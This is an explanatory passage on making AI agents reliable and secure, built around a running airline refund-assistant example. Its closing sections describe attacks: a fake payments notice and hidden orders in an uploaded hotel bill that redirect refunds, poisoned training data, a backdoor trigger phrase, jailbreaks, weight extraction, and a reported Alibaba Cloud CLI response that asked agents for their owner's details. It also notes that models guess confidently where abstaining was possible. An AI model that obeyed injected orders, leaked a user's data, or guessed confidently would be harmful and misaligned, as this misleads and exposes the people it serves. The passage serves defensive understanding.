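Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied this formula to the airline tasks described earlier and to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They ran each task five times unchanged. They also tested five rewordings of each instruction, simulated faults that occurred with a probability of 20%, and harmless changes to the format of dates and database fields.

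Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, which would make an airline's bills hard to forecast. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts differ more. Overall reliability on GAIA hardly improved from older models to newer ones.

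The agents handled the faults and format changes well, and most models scored near the top of the scale. However, the researchers note that they tested only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice.

They also asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, had improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did especially well. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent can be good at one and useless at the other. If the assistant says "80%" after every claim and is right 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but the airline can't tell from those scores which claims a person should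 review.

The researchers left out the faulty airline tasks, which had made some models look more overconfident than they were. An agent could solve one of these tasks, say so confidently, and lose marks because the answer key was wrong.

They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. They scored safety separately, by multiplying the chance of a rule breach by its average severity.

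The study covers only two sets of tasks and uses one scaffold for each, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the temperature where they are most accurate. Reasoning models kept their default settings, so some of their variation may come from random sampling, but they were still generally more reliable than the other models.

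Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, so consistency could eventually come from improving models alone. But the agents they tested were far from that accurate.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

*The Hot Mess of AI* asks how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency and how much from a steady tendency to get things wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics:

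error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose an airline's assistant handles a claim that the airline ought to pay, with a payment counted as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the assistant pays nine times in ten, its average answer is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of the error. If a second assistant pays only one time in ten, the variance is still 0.09, but the squared bias rises to 0.81 and variance makes up 10% of the error. The second assistant tends to refuse, and more attempts would not change that.

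The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025. The tests covered science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which might have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered.

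Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but their coherence depended on the difficulty of the question. Variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers and left its bias unchanged. Averaging is harder with actions, because an agent usually can't undo one and try again.

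Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They say the models' training goals did not differ much from what people wanted in these tasks, and they worry that bias would dominate where the two did differ. For example, an assistant that the airline had rewarded for closing complaints quickly might refuse valid claims very consistently. The researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next in two of the tests, so some of the variance they measured there may be a response to different inputs.

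### Sensitivity to wording

Determinism applies only to a particular set-up. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, does not carry over to a different type of chip or a new version of the software, so an airline that upgraded its servers might get different results if it reran some old claims.

The more common problem is that people rarely send exactly the same input twice. Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores varied considerably between models, and the latest models were generally only a little better. The researchers found it odd that agents could recover from real technical failures but do worse when instructions were harmlessly reworded.

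The measure may understate the problem because it compares averages. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had previously solved and solve ten it had previously failed, the agent would get a perfect score even though 20 results had changed.

Determinism makes this sensitivity easier to study but does not reduce it. An engineer who changes one word and sees a different decision can be sure that the word caused it. Repeatable output may also help an inspector check for tampering.

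Determinism might not have helped the passenger on Tuesday either. The two passengers sent identical messages, but the assistant's prompt also contained results from the booking database, including a different name and booking number for each passenger, so the model received two different inputs. A deterministic assistant could have paid the first passenger and refused the second, and it would have done the same every time the airline reran the two claims.

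## How outputs are made reliable

An airline can keep many of its assistant's wrong decisions from reaching passengers, though it can't buy an assistant that always decides correctly. Engineers mostly use four methods. The assistant can decline doubtful claims, a statistical procedure can give its answers a known error rate, software can restrict the form of those answers, and another program or a person can check them before the airline pays. Each method offers some guarantee, which depends on an assumption that may fail.

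### Declining to answer

An assistant abstains when it declines to answer or act, or passes the case to a person. This costs something too, because a person then has to do the work. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

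p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the assistant's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points.

The airline can work out its own threshold from its costs. If a correct automatic decision saves $4 of staff time compared with passing the claim to an employee, and a wrong one costs $196 in lost money and complaints, the penalty is 49 times the reward and t is 98%. A much lower threshold would do for a question about which terminal a flight leaves from.

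Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring language models teaches them to ignore such thresholds. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets t to zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a better expected score than "I don't know". The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes invented facts. A developer who wants to top the leaderboards therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses when it is unsure.

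School examinations have the same problem, and some of them, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to do likewise and to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the instructions state it, one model can adapt to all of them. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

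Models make things up even before anyone trains them to do well on tests, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. A base model is one that has had only its initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such a model's errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday examples in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, the model will get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, minus some correction terms. One of those terms measures miscalibration, so a badly calibrated base model could make fewer errors than this.

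The researchers do not conclude that false answers are unavoidable. A program that had a table of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make up an answer. But it would be of little use to most people as a general assistant.

An abstention threshold works only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. If the assistant reports 99% confidence on a group of claims but gets only 90% right, they all pass the airline's 98% threshold and cost it an average of $16 each (0.9 × $4 − 0.1 × $196). Kalai and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated, but later training that favours successful answers can make them less so. Good calibration overall can also hide overconfidence about one kind of claim, so the airline would need to check confidence against results separately for, say, claims about tickets shared with partner airlines.

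### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

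Models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Greater knowledge evidently doesn't make a model more restrained. Settings can also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's falls from 11% to 4% when users lower its reasoning effort from high to medium, according to the standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

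Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for accuracy in the same standings, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or incomplete. That implies a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort got only 58% right, but its net score of 54 means it got about 4% wrong.

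Which of the two is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for a 50% threshold, and Fable scores 67 to Carbon's 54. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable would score about −29 (79 − 9 × 12) and Carbon about 22 (58 − 9 × 4). Carbon moves ahead at a penalty of between 2 and 3 points. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have declined more questions if it had been told about the larger penalty.

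Artificial Analysis has also begun to count whether models refrain from guessing in its main ranking. The October revision of its Intelligence Index gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although a developer can still raise its model's accuracy score by having it guess.

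None of these questions involved refunds, and the airline's assistant can look up a booking instead of recalling it. The rates are still a reason not to assume that a model will tell the user when the database returns nothing useful.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold relies on the model's confidence. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, can give a guarantee even if that confidence is badly calibrated. It returns a set of answers instead of one, and ensures that the set contains the right answer at a rate the operator chooses.

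Suppose the airline accepts a 10% error rate, and staff have established the right decision for 99 past claims. The procedure runs as follows.

1. For each past claim, take the probability that the model gave to the right decision and subtract it from 1. The result is the claim's score, and a high score means that the truth surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
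3. For a new claim, calculate a score for every possible decision in the same way, and keep each decision whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th score is 0.70, the set will contain every decision the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 92% to "approve" for a claim, the set contains only "approve". If it gives 55% to "refuse", 40% to "approve" and 5% to "pay half", the set contains "refuse" and "approve", so the airline knows to ask a person.

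The cut-off is the 90th score because the new claim makes a hundredth. If the new claim comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right decision is equally likely to take any place in the order from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set includes the right decision. In general, with n past claims and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at this position, rounded up to a whole number:

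(n + 1) × (1 − α)

The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets, and a set that contains every possible decision is useless. Requiring a lower error rate also makes the sets larger. For a 1% error rate, the airline would have to use the largest of its 99 scores as the cut-off, so one very unusual past claim could put nearly every decision into every set.

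The 90% is an average over both possible samples of past claims and kinds of claim. An unlucky sample of 99 claims can easily leave the true rate 3 percentage points lower, while with 999 claims the typical deviation is about 1 point. The rate can also differ between kinds of claim. If five claims in six are simple and the set always contains the right decision for them, the overall rate can be 90% even if the set contains the right decision for only 40% of the rest.

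If an airline pays automatically whenever the set contains a single decision, the error rate on those claims can be higher than the overall rate. Suppose half of all claims produce a set of two decisions, one of which is always right, and the other half produce a single decision that is right 80% of the time. The sets contain the right decision for 90% of claims, as promised, but one in five automatic decisions is wrong. The airline has to measure the error rate on single-decision claims separately and adjust the cut-off until that rate is acceptable.

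Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the method on language models in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They found that the uncertainty it measured closely tracked the model's accuracy, so an operator could use that uncertainty to filter out poor answers. Multiple-choice questions suit the method because they have a short list of possible answers. Free text has endless possible answers, so in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each reply into separate claims and removed the least certain ones until everything left was correct at the chosen rate. On factual questions and mathematics problems, they reached guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

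Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, pointed out that this kind of filter can be more reliable on some topics than others, and that it can delete a lot of true and valuable material because the confidence scores are imperfect. They developed versions that reduce both problems. Still, a guarantee of 80% or even 90% is well below the 98% that the airline needed, given its costs.

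All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the claims, old and new, is equally likely, so no one could pick the new claim out of a shuffled pile of all 100 except by chance. Ordinary business often violates this assumption. Hundreds of similar claims arrive together after a storm, and when the fare rules change, decisions that were right last year become wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists dependence between successive items in a data stream as one cause of such violations. The airline can partly cope by recalculating the cut-off from recent claims.

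An attacker is harder to deal with, because the attacker chooses the input after the airline has set the cut-off. A fraudster might try different wordings until the model gives 97% to "approve" for a claim that should be refused. The right decision then has a score of 0.97, above the cut-off of 0.70, so the set contains only "approve". The set is wrong for every message like this, and it looks as certain as the sets for the easiest honest claims. If such messages made up 5% of the traffic, the share of all sets that contain the right decision would fall from 90% to 85.5%, which the airline might not notice for weeks. Recalculating the cut-off from recent claims won't help unless somebody has worked out which ones were fraudulent.

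### Constrained output

The payment program can act on a request only if it has the right format. Without constraints, a language model may add a friendly sentence, misspell a field or write "two hundred and forty" where the program needs digits. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by restricting which tokens the software can select. The operator supplies the rules of the format, and before selecting each token, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid request. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the probabilities of the valid tokens so that they add up to 1, and selects from them as usual.

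The finished output is then certain to fit the format, provided that the rules are correct and the model doesn't run out of permitted length halfway through. Its contents may still be wrong. Here is a refund form from a passenger who overslept:

| Field | What the form allows | What the assistant wrote | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | One of the passenger's own bookings | The Lisbon trip | Correct |
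| Reason | One of eight codes | Airline cancelled the flight | The flight left on time |
| Decision | Approve or refuse | Approve | The fare rules say refuse |
| Amount | Any sum up to the ticket price | $240 | Nothing is due |

All four entries are allowed, but three are wrong. The payment program would accept the form, whereas a badly formatted request might have stopped the payment.

Constraints can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose that at the decision field the model gives 45% to "approve", 15% to "refuse" and 40% to various ways of saying that the case is unclear. The form doesn't allow the last group, so the software removes it and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. An airline that took the model's confidence from the form would see 75% for "approve", although the model gave it only 45%. Adding "review" to the permitted decisions is an easy fix. Putting the reason before the decision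 also helps, because a model that writes one token at a time can't base its decision on reasons it hasn't yet written.

The best use of a form may be to avoid relying on the model for facts. The booking database already records whether a flight left, what the passenger paid and which card they used. If ordinary code fills in those fields, the assistant can't get them wrong, and it only has to work out what the passenger wants and which rule applies.

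### Voting, tests and verifiers

Checking outputs helps because some mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. The simplest check is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time.

This figure is correct only if every claim is equally difficult. Suppose the assistant is always right on three-quarters of claims. The remaining quarter involve a partner airline's rules that it tends to misread, and each run has only a 20% chance of deciding them correctly. Its average accuracy is still 80%. But on the difficult claims most runs agree on the wrong decision, so the vote is right only about 6% of the time, and voting lowers the assistant's overall accuracy to about 76%. Hägele and colleagues make the same point in their finding that averaging removes scatter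 and leaves bias untouched.

The votes are more useful for identifying doubtful answers. If the airline in this example passed every claim with a split vote to its staff, they would receive about 17% of claims, and the error rate on the rest would fall by half, to about 10%. The remaining errors would be those on which all five runs agreed.

Different models' mistakes also overlap, which limits the benefit of using several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The overlap was especially large among the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Pan and colleagues similarly report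 that teams of agents built on one model often fail together, and they warn engineers not to multiply the agents' failure rates as if they were independent. If the airline's assistant and its checker each miss one bad claim in 20, one in 400 would get past both if their errors were independent, but one in 20 would if they miss the same claims.

A verifier is a separate program or model that checks a proposed decision. It works best when it uses different information from the assistant. For example, a passenger's story can't mislead a verifier that sees only the booking record, but it may mislead one that reads the same message as the assistant. Even a good verifier creates extra work and misses some errors. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a verifier that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions will raise about 88 alarms. Only 40 of those alarms will be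 for real errors, and the other 10 errors will go undetected.

Pan and colleagues want verifiers to check the reasoning as well as the result, because they count a right answer from an invalid argument as a failure. This is sensible for refunds, since an assistant that correctly pays a passenger only because it misread the date will probably get a later claim wrong. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a valid argument is weak evidence that the next decision will be right.

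Before releasing the assistant, the airline can test it on a collection of old claims with known answers. If it handles 300 randomly chosen claims without a mistake, the airline can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because an assistant with a 1% error rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The result applies to claims like those in the collection and to the assistant exactly as tested. Pan and colleagues say that a change of prompt, policy, model or tool may invalidate earlier evidence, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects.

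### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification can show that a program meets its specification on every input, whereas tests cover only some inputs. Someone writes a precise specification of what the program must do, then a mathematical proof that the program does it. A small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Until recently, these proofs took experts years to write, so hardly anyone wrote them for everyday software.

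Language models have greatly reduced the work needed to formally verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure.

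The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof checker. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents, and let certain inputs write past the end of a memory buffer.

A language model can be trusted to write a proof because a proof checker can verify it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A vote among models would not offer this protection, since they could all accept the same mistake. A model can't be trusted with refund claims in the same way, because no program can confirm that a passenger's account of a missed connection is true.

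A proof also guarantees only what its specification covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October project covered 239 starting points within the libraries, in a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open processor design. The proofs show that the programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They generally don't show that the programs produce correct results, though in one case Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to the published standard.

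This gap matters more to the airline than any crash, because a payment program can refund the same ticket twice while running smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules of how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule out the double refund, somebody has to think of it and add a rule to the specification, for example that total refunds on a ticket never exceed the price paid. A proof that the program follows this rule would hold whatever the assistant asked for.

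In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and the right model of the machine. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it seems right. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but doesn't place much confidence in the words "formally verified", because verified systems can still have bugs.

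Some of the gaps in formal verification are closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. The proof covers the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

Formal proof can make the code around the model dependable, in particular the code that moves the money. But no one has a specification for the assistant's judgement itself. The requirement "pay the passengers who deserve it" is not a statement about memory and instructions, and there is no obvious way to start proving it from a language model's weights.

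### The fallback plan

Every method described so far will sometimes leave the airline without a usable decision, because the confidence is too low, the set has two members, the verifier rejects the output or the database is down. A fallback plan sets out what happens next. The European Commission's expert group asked for such a plan and suggested that the system could either switch from a statistical method to fixed rules or ask a person before continuing.

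Fixed rules suit common, simple cases. The airline could write a rule that refunds the full fare if it cancelled the flight and the ticket is unused. The rule can't interpret a long letter about a sick relative, but it applies the same way to every passenger. When passengers ask questions, a fallback could quote the published policy word for word. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Pan and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which quoting the policy would have avoided.

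People can handle the remaining claims if there are enough reviewers. Suppose the assistant receives 2,000 claims on a normal day and passes 8%, or 160, to a team that can review 500 a day. If a storm brings 10,000 claims, the team would receive 800 at the same rate, and the share will probably rise because storms produce unusual claims. Lowering the threshold would reduce the team's load, but the assistant would then decide more claims by itself just when its calibration is least reliable. An airline that has planned for this would let the queue grow and tell passengers how long they will wait. Tired reviewers may also start approving whatever the assistant suggests, so it may be better to show them the claim before the suggestion.

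Pan and colleagues count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and either abstains or asks for human help. An airline that measured its assistant only by the share of claims it closed would count this as a failure, and would soon have an assistant that guesses instead.

Together, these methods might have worked as follows for the companion whose refund the assistant refused on Tuesday. Code fills in the booking, flight and fare from the database. The model assigns 55% to "refuse" and 40% to "approve". Because 55% is far below the 98% threshold and the conformal set contains both decisions, the assistant abstains. The fallback rule then approves the refund because the flight was cancelled and the ticket was unused, and a program proven unable to pay twice refunds the fare. Both passengers get their money, even though the model still gives "refuse" the higher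 probability.

A confident mistake is more likely to pass the checks. If the assistant misreads a partner airline's rule, it may assign 99% confidence to the wrong answer, produce a valid form and repeat the error on all five runs. A verifier built on the same model may well accept it too. The airline's best chance of catching such errors is to have staff check a random sample of the decisions that passed. If 2% of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one error. The corrected claims can then go into the next calibration set.

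Wednesday's message could get past the same checks, because its author can keep rewriting it. A rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the ticket would stop the payment however persuasive the fake notice was, because the rule doesn't use any information from the message.

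## What counts as compromise by a third party

A system is compromised when a third party gains unauthorised influence over its behaviour or unauthorised access to its protected contents. The definition has to cover more than theft. Sending refunds only to the original card protects the airline's money, but an attacker may instead want to see passengers' travel plans, copy the model, or disable the service. For the refund assistant, a third party is anyone other than the company that trained the model (its developer), the airline (its operator) and a passenger dealing with their own booking (an authorised user).

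The stranger who wrote on Wednesday could use the chat window, as anyone can, but had no right to redirect another passenger's refund. Authorisation therefore has to be defined for particular acts as well as for people, and most of the difficult cases depend on which acts a person is authorised to perform.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers traditionally want a system to have three properties. Integrity means that nobody changes what the system does without authority, and Wednesday's payment violated it. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't take what the system holds, which for an AI system includes its weights, training data, instructions and any records it can look up. Availability means that people entitled to the service can get it when they need it.

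Attacks on availability fit the definition of compromise less neatly than the other two kinds. Someone who blocks access to the assistant doesn't steer its decisions or see its data, but they do determine whether it answers at all, which seems enough influence over its behaviour to count.

The properties can also conflict. If an airline suspects tampering, it can switch the assistant off, which protects its money and its passengers' records but leaves the passengers without the service.

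### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. It treats predictive AI, such as a program that labels images, separately from generative AI, such as the refund assistant.

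For generative AI, they list four attacker goals. Three correspond to the classical security properties, although they say "privacy" where other security engineers would say "confidentiality", and apply the term to stolen weights as well as personal data. The fourth is misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

An attacker may be able to send the model messages, change a document or web page that it will read, tamper with its training data, or alter the model itself. These are the main combinations, with an airline example of each:

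| Goal | What happens at the airline | Stage | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A fake notice redirects another passenger's refund | In use | Send messages |
| Integrity | A hotel bill that a passenger uploads contains hidden orders for the assistant | In use | Change what the model reads |
| Integrity | False records teach the next version to approve one travel agent's claims | Training | Change training data |
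| Integrity | The airline downloads a model that approves any claim containing a secret phrase | Before use | Alter the model |
| Privacy | A stranger gets the assistant to reveal a passenger's itinerary | In use | Send messages |
| Availability | Messages that provoke enormous replies slow the service for everyone | In use | Send messages |
| Misuse | A user gets the assistant to write scam emails | In use | Send messages |

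In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it and can only use it as a customer would. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders test against it because it is the worst case. An airline that builds its assistant on a model with downloadable weights should probably assume that attackers have studied the same model. Keeping a model secret gives only partial protection because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones.

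The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It excludes accidental failures, such as Tuesday's refusal, and leaves conventional hacking to other taxonomies. If a thief guessed an employee's password and rewrote the instructions of the airline's assistant, the assistant would be just as compromised, but this taxonomy would not cover the attack.

### Attacks on availability

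The simplest way to deny service is to flood a server with requests, which works on any website. An attacker can also overload a language model with fewer requests by making it write long replies, which take more computation. Suppose an ordinary reply from the assistant takes 200 tokens, and an attacker finds a message that makes it write 20,000. Each such message then uses as much computation as 100 ordinary ones. NIST calls this an energy-latency attack, and it requires no inside knowledge. Limiting the length of replies would remove most of the attacker's advantage.

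A third party can also target the fallback plan. On a normal day, the airline's assistant passes about 160 claims to a team that can review 500. If someone sent 400 invented claims a day, each too confusing for the assistant to decide, the team would fall behind by 60 claims every day, and honest passengers would face increasingly long waits. This would happen even though the assistant was abstaining as its designers intended. A storm could produce the same queue and harm passengers just as much, but that would not count as compromise by a third party.

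### What an attacker can take

Attackers often target the assistant's instructions, because these may reveal which claims it approves without asking a person. The assistant's data may matter more to passengers. If the airline trained a model further on past claims, the model might memorise parts of them. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes attached a detail to the wrong person. Attackers who already know part of a record can generally extract more of the rest.

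Even without recovering any text, an attacker may be able to infer that a particular record was in the training data. This is called membership inference. Training reduces a model's loss, or prediction error, on the examples it learns from, so if the loss on a record is below some threshold, such as the average loss on the training examples, the attacker can guess that the record was among them. If the training data consisted of refund claims on medical grounds, a correct guess would reveal that a named passenger had been ill.

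The weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying for it, privately search it for weaknesses, and retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer has no way to recall the copy.

An attacker can extract a model without breaking in, by sending it many queries and using the answers to work out its weights or build an imitation. For some models, the attacker can treat the answers as equations and solve for the weights. The attacker can also train a new model on the answers, choosing each query to be as informative as possible. Researchers have also recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off while running them.

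Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and others showing that exact extraction is impossible and that finding even a functionally equivalent model is, in general, computationally prohibitive. But a competitor would only need a model that does nearly as well on the tasks customers pay for.

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy honest customer might also reach. Limiting queries and checking for suspicious ones can help against extraction, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these defenses.

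Whether this kind of copying is a compromise depends on what "protected contents" means. Nobody took the weights, and Claude would have given each answer to any customer. But a model's value lies largely in how it answers, and the company's terms forbade this use. People who think AI developers took other people's writing without permission may have little sympathy for the complaint. The false accounts make the access unauthorised either way, but it is debatable whether millions of ordinary answers together count as protected contents.

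### Difficult cases

In a jailbreak, a user, such as a subscriber, persuades a chatbot to write something that its developer trained it to refuse. Whether this is compromise by a third party depends on whether the subscriber counts as one. One view is that the subscriber is an authorised user who has broken the terms of service but compromised nothing. The other view is that the developer authorised only uses within the rules, so anyone who breaks them is acting as an outsider. NIST does not have to choose between these views because it has a separate category for misuse, under which jailbreaks are attacks but are not equated with attacks on other users.

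A more helpful test may be what the user gained. A subscriber who obtains a forbidden poem gains control of very little. A passenger who talks an airline's assistant into an undeserved refund has used it to take the airline's money, which no passenger has the authority to do. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals is the operator of their own copy, so they can't compromise it, however dangerous the result may be.

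Suppose a travel site falsely states that the airline refunds every fare after a two-hour delay, and the assistant reads the page and pays a refund. A new clerk might have made the same mistake. Whoever wrote the page is clearly a third party and influenced the assistant, so whether this counts as compromise depends on whether the influence was unauthorised. Anyone may publish a web page, and a definition that counted every false statement as compromise would treat many ordinary pages as attacks.

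One test for compromise is whether a text gets the system to treat its author as someone entitled to give orders. Wednesday's fake notice does this by posing as the payments department, while the travel site only supplies a false fact. This test is better than asking whether the text would fool a machine but not a competent person, because the notice might fool a competent person, and it seems wrong to excuse it for being well written. Some people would also count a false fact that its author planted specifically to trigger refunds. They have a reasonable case, because NIST defines an integrity violation by its result, output that serves the attacker's objective.

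According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool in December 2026. After about an hour, some calls returned a long block of English text addressed to his AI agent. It contained a request for his login name and email address, his computer's public IP address, the agent's model, task and instructions, and the tools it could use. The queries needed none of this information. According to Cornelißen's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the text also included a threat to refuse the agent's requests if it did not comply and an offer of a code that would unlock further requests.

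Alibaba Cloud said that the developer's rapid automated calls had triggered an anti-abuse measure, and that it would use any details it collected only for security. It promised to stop sending such requests as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. Its explanation is incomplete because the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. His checks suggested that the text came from the company's own servers, but he ran them on one machine, and another user could not reproduce the result.

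Alibaba Cloud ran the service but not the agent, so it was a third party to the agent. It was entitled to refuse the requests or to ask the customer who he was. Websites routinely ask visitors to identify themselves, and this request was in plain English. But the influence the company sought over the agent was unauthorised, because it addressed the request to software that might hand over the owner's details without consulting him, and the agent's instructions could have contained business secrets. The developer sent nothing, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had complied, so the episode is best described as an attempted compromise.

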